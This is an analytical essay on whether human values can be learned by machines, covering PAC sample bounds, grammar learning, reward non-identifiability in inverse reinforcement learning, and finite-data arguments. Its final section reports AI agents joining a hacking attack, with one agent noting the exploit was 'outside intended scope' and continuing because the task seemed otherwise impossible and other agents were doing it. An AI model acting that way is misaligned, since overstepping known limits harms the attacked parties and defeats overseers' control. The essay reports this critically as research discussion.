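How much information a target contains does not determine whether it is learnable in Gold's sense, but it affects how many examples a learner may need. The standard calculation comes from Valiant's model of *probably approximately correct* learning, which *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes as weaker than identification in the limit. The learner receives random cases, each correctly labeled as permitted or forbidden. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of such cases.

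Let H be a finite class of rules that includes the right one, and let |H| be the number of rules in it. The learner picks any rule that agrees with all the labels so far. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any bad rule in the class survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

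m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

If a description of someone's values takes up to a million bits, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ candidates, and ln|H| is about 693,000. With ε and δ both equal to 0.01, about 69 million labeled examples are enough. If each label takes ten seconds, that is roughly a year's work for 96 people, which is expensive, but a company or a government could afford it.

Each additional bit in the description of the values adds only about 69 examples, so values twice as complex would need twice as many. Reducing the chance of failure from one in 100 to one in a billion adds only about 1,600. Greater accuracy requires far more examples, about 693 billion for an error rate of one in a million. These numbers are sufficient, but a learner that starts with a good idea of which rules are likely can often manage with fewer.

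The calculation assumes that the examples include both permitted and forbidden acts, labeled as such. If the machine sees only permitted acts, the rule that everything is permitted fits every example, however many there are. The calculation also assumes that the machine will later face the same mix of cases it learned from. Even then, a machine that errs in 1 percent of cases could make all its errors in rare situations where a mistake would be disastrous.

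It also leaves out computation. Checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ rules one at a time is impossible, so the learner needs a better way to find one that fits. *On Controllability of AI* raises this concern, quoting Valiant's view that only certain simple classes are known to be learnable with realistic resources. The paper says human values may fall outside those classes but does not prove that they do, and results of this kind concern the worst cases.

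Arbital makes a related distinction between the complexity of values and the complexity of a rule for learning them. A short program might be able to work out what people want by studying them, even if a full description of what they want would be very long. According to the entry, there is no strong reason to think that such a program must be complex if the machine only has to identify one particular job and do it safely, though nobody has proposed a satisfactory one. A comment on Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* also expresses doubt that the high information content of values matters very much.

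### What children's grammar shows

The optimistic argument is right that a very complicated target can still be learnable in practice. Children learn grammar, and language models have learned to write grammatical sentences without a built-in human grammar. So complexity alone is not a good reason to think values are unlearnable. But these examples are much weaker evidence that a machine will learn values reliably, because grammar is an easier target in several ways.

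The most important difference between learning a language and learning values is that usage determines what is grammatical. If all the speakers of a language start using a new construction, it becomes part of the language, so what a child hears is nearly always correct. But if every official in a city takes bribes, a machine that learns from them will learn that bribery is normal, but not whether it is right.

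Languages may also have lost features that children found hard to learn, and moral codes may have too. But that would make the codes easier to learn for people with human emotions and upbringings, not necessarily for a machine that has neither. The experiments on moral rules are also limited evidence, because participants mostly chose between a few versions of a single rule.

Rare errors also matter less in grammar than in values. A child who never learns to use an unusual construction will still be understood, but a machine that is right about ordinary conduct and wrong about one rare kind of emergency might do great harm. Most records of its behavior would not show the mistake.

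However, a machine might not need complete knowledge of values. It can act well by choosing only acts it has good reason to think are permitted, which is easier than recognizing every violation. Like a speaker who keeps to simple sentences, such a cautious machine would be less useful when a task required something unfamiliar.

### Behavior that fits different values

Some obstacles to learning values would remain even if Gold's theorem were false. One is that a person's behavior depends on both their values and their ability to act on them, and an observer sees only the behavior.

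AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in *Figuring out what Alice wants* with a game of poker. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and expect to lose. Her behavior outside the game, such as how she responds when Bob flirts with her, would normally settle the matter. Armstrong argues that this relies on assumptions about how people in love behave. An agent could want Bob's love but act in every situation exactly as a person who wanted money would.

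Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this result. Everything a person does fits the theory that they want certain things and pursue them perfectly. It also fits the theory that they want the opposite and always choose the worst way to get it, or that they want nothing and follow habits. Preferring the simplest theory does not solve the problem, because the absurd theories can be about as simple as the true one.

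This differs from Gold's problem, where a complete text determines its language and the learner fails only because it must settle on an answer after finitely many strings. In Armstrong's case, two people with different values could behave identically in every possible situation, so even a complete record of their behavior would not distinguish them. Labeling every act as one the person would or would not perform would not help either.

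The same ambiguity appears in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to use a person's behavior to infer their reward function, a numerical measure of what they want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions usually fit the same behavior, and identifies exactly which ones do under the most common models of how people choose. It also determines how far real behavior can depart from each model before the conclusions become unreliable.

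Observing a person in different circumstances can remove much of the ambiguity about what they want. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner that can freely redesign the environment needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, assuming the person's choices are partly random in a known way. Both results depend on knowing how people turn what they want into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be inferred from behavior.

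Armstrong nevertheless calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People usually agree on whether someone is angry, or whether being drunk has clouded their judgment, so they must share many assumptions about how behavior reflects values. A machine could learn these assumptions and use them to interpret anyone's behavior. A critic in the discussion of the essay objected that the assumptions are no easier to identify from behavior than the values are. Armstrong agreed that the two tasks are equally hard but argued that both can be solved, because a learner can also study the brain processes that produce behavior. Language models may be another source of evidence about the shared assumptions, since they can often identify what a character in a written story wants.

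### Situations that nobody has demonstrated

In Gold's model, every string of the target language eventually appears, but most of what people care about never shows up in their behavior. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Someone who has never encountered a scorpion has had no chance to show this preference. The problem becomes more serious as machines become more capable, because they can bring about more unprecedented situations, including new technologies and new kinds of catastrophe.

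De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem can be solved because people want many things for the sake of other things. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and therefore that she would want other protection against it. The value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks vaccination reduces her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. Vaccination then raises her expected value from −10 to −4, so it is worth 6 to her even if she doesn't value it for its own sake.

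This explains how we can be confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. In Gold's terms, it is built-in knowledge that rules out candidate values that do not fit together in this way. But it works only as far as the machine knows a person's basic values and beliefs. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when those beliefs are false, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless.

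### Finite data

The philosopher Marcus Arvan has argued that aligning language models with human values is provably impossible. As Smart and colleagues summarize his argument, a model learns from a finite series of observations, and infinitely many "misaligned" functions fit any such series, so the model is always much more likely than not to eventually depart from the behavior people wanted.

The first step is correct, and it resembles Pinker's point that infinitely many grammars fit any finite sample of sentences. Gold's theorem is a different result, which shows that a learner fails on some classes even with endless data. The conclusion about probability does not follow from the first step. Even if there are infinitely many bad functions and only a few good ones, their number would make the bad ones more probable only if training were equally likely to produce any function, and it isn't.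 By the same reasoning, a child who has heard finitely many sentences would almost certainly start speaking some other language. Whether a model generalizes as people want depends on which functions its training favors.

Finite data do make it hard to know whether a model has learned the right thing. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a recent result that finite observations cannot generally certify good behavior over an unlimited range of inputs. Gold's learner has the same difficulty, since it may have found the right answer but usually has no way to confirm it. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a full account of what people want, lists dangers that would remain in practice, including that the account may be acted on too early and that an account learned in familiar situations may not hold in new ones.

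### Knowing values and acting on them

Gold's learner succeeds by identifying the right language. A machine that could correctly describe human values might still not follow them, just as most liars know that lying is wrong and lie anyway.

Großmann describes an incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI took part in a hacking attack involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, the agents recognized that nobody had intended the attack, but they carried on. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but continued on the grounds that the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. That agent had already recognized the limit, so it would have learned nothing new from more examples of permitted conduct.
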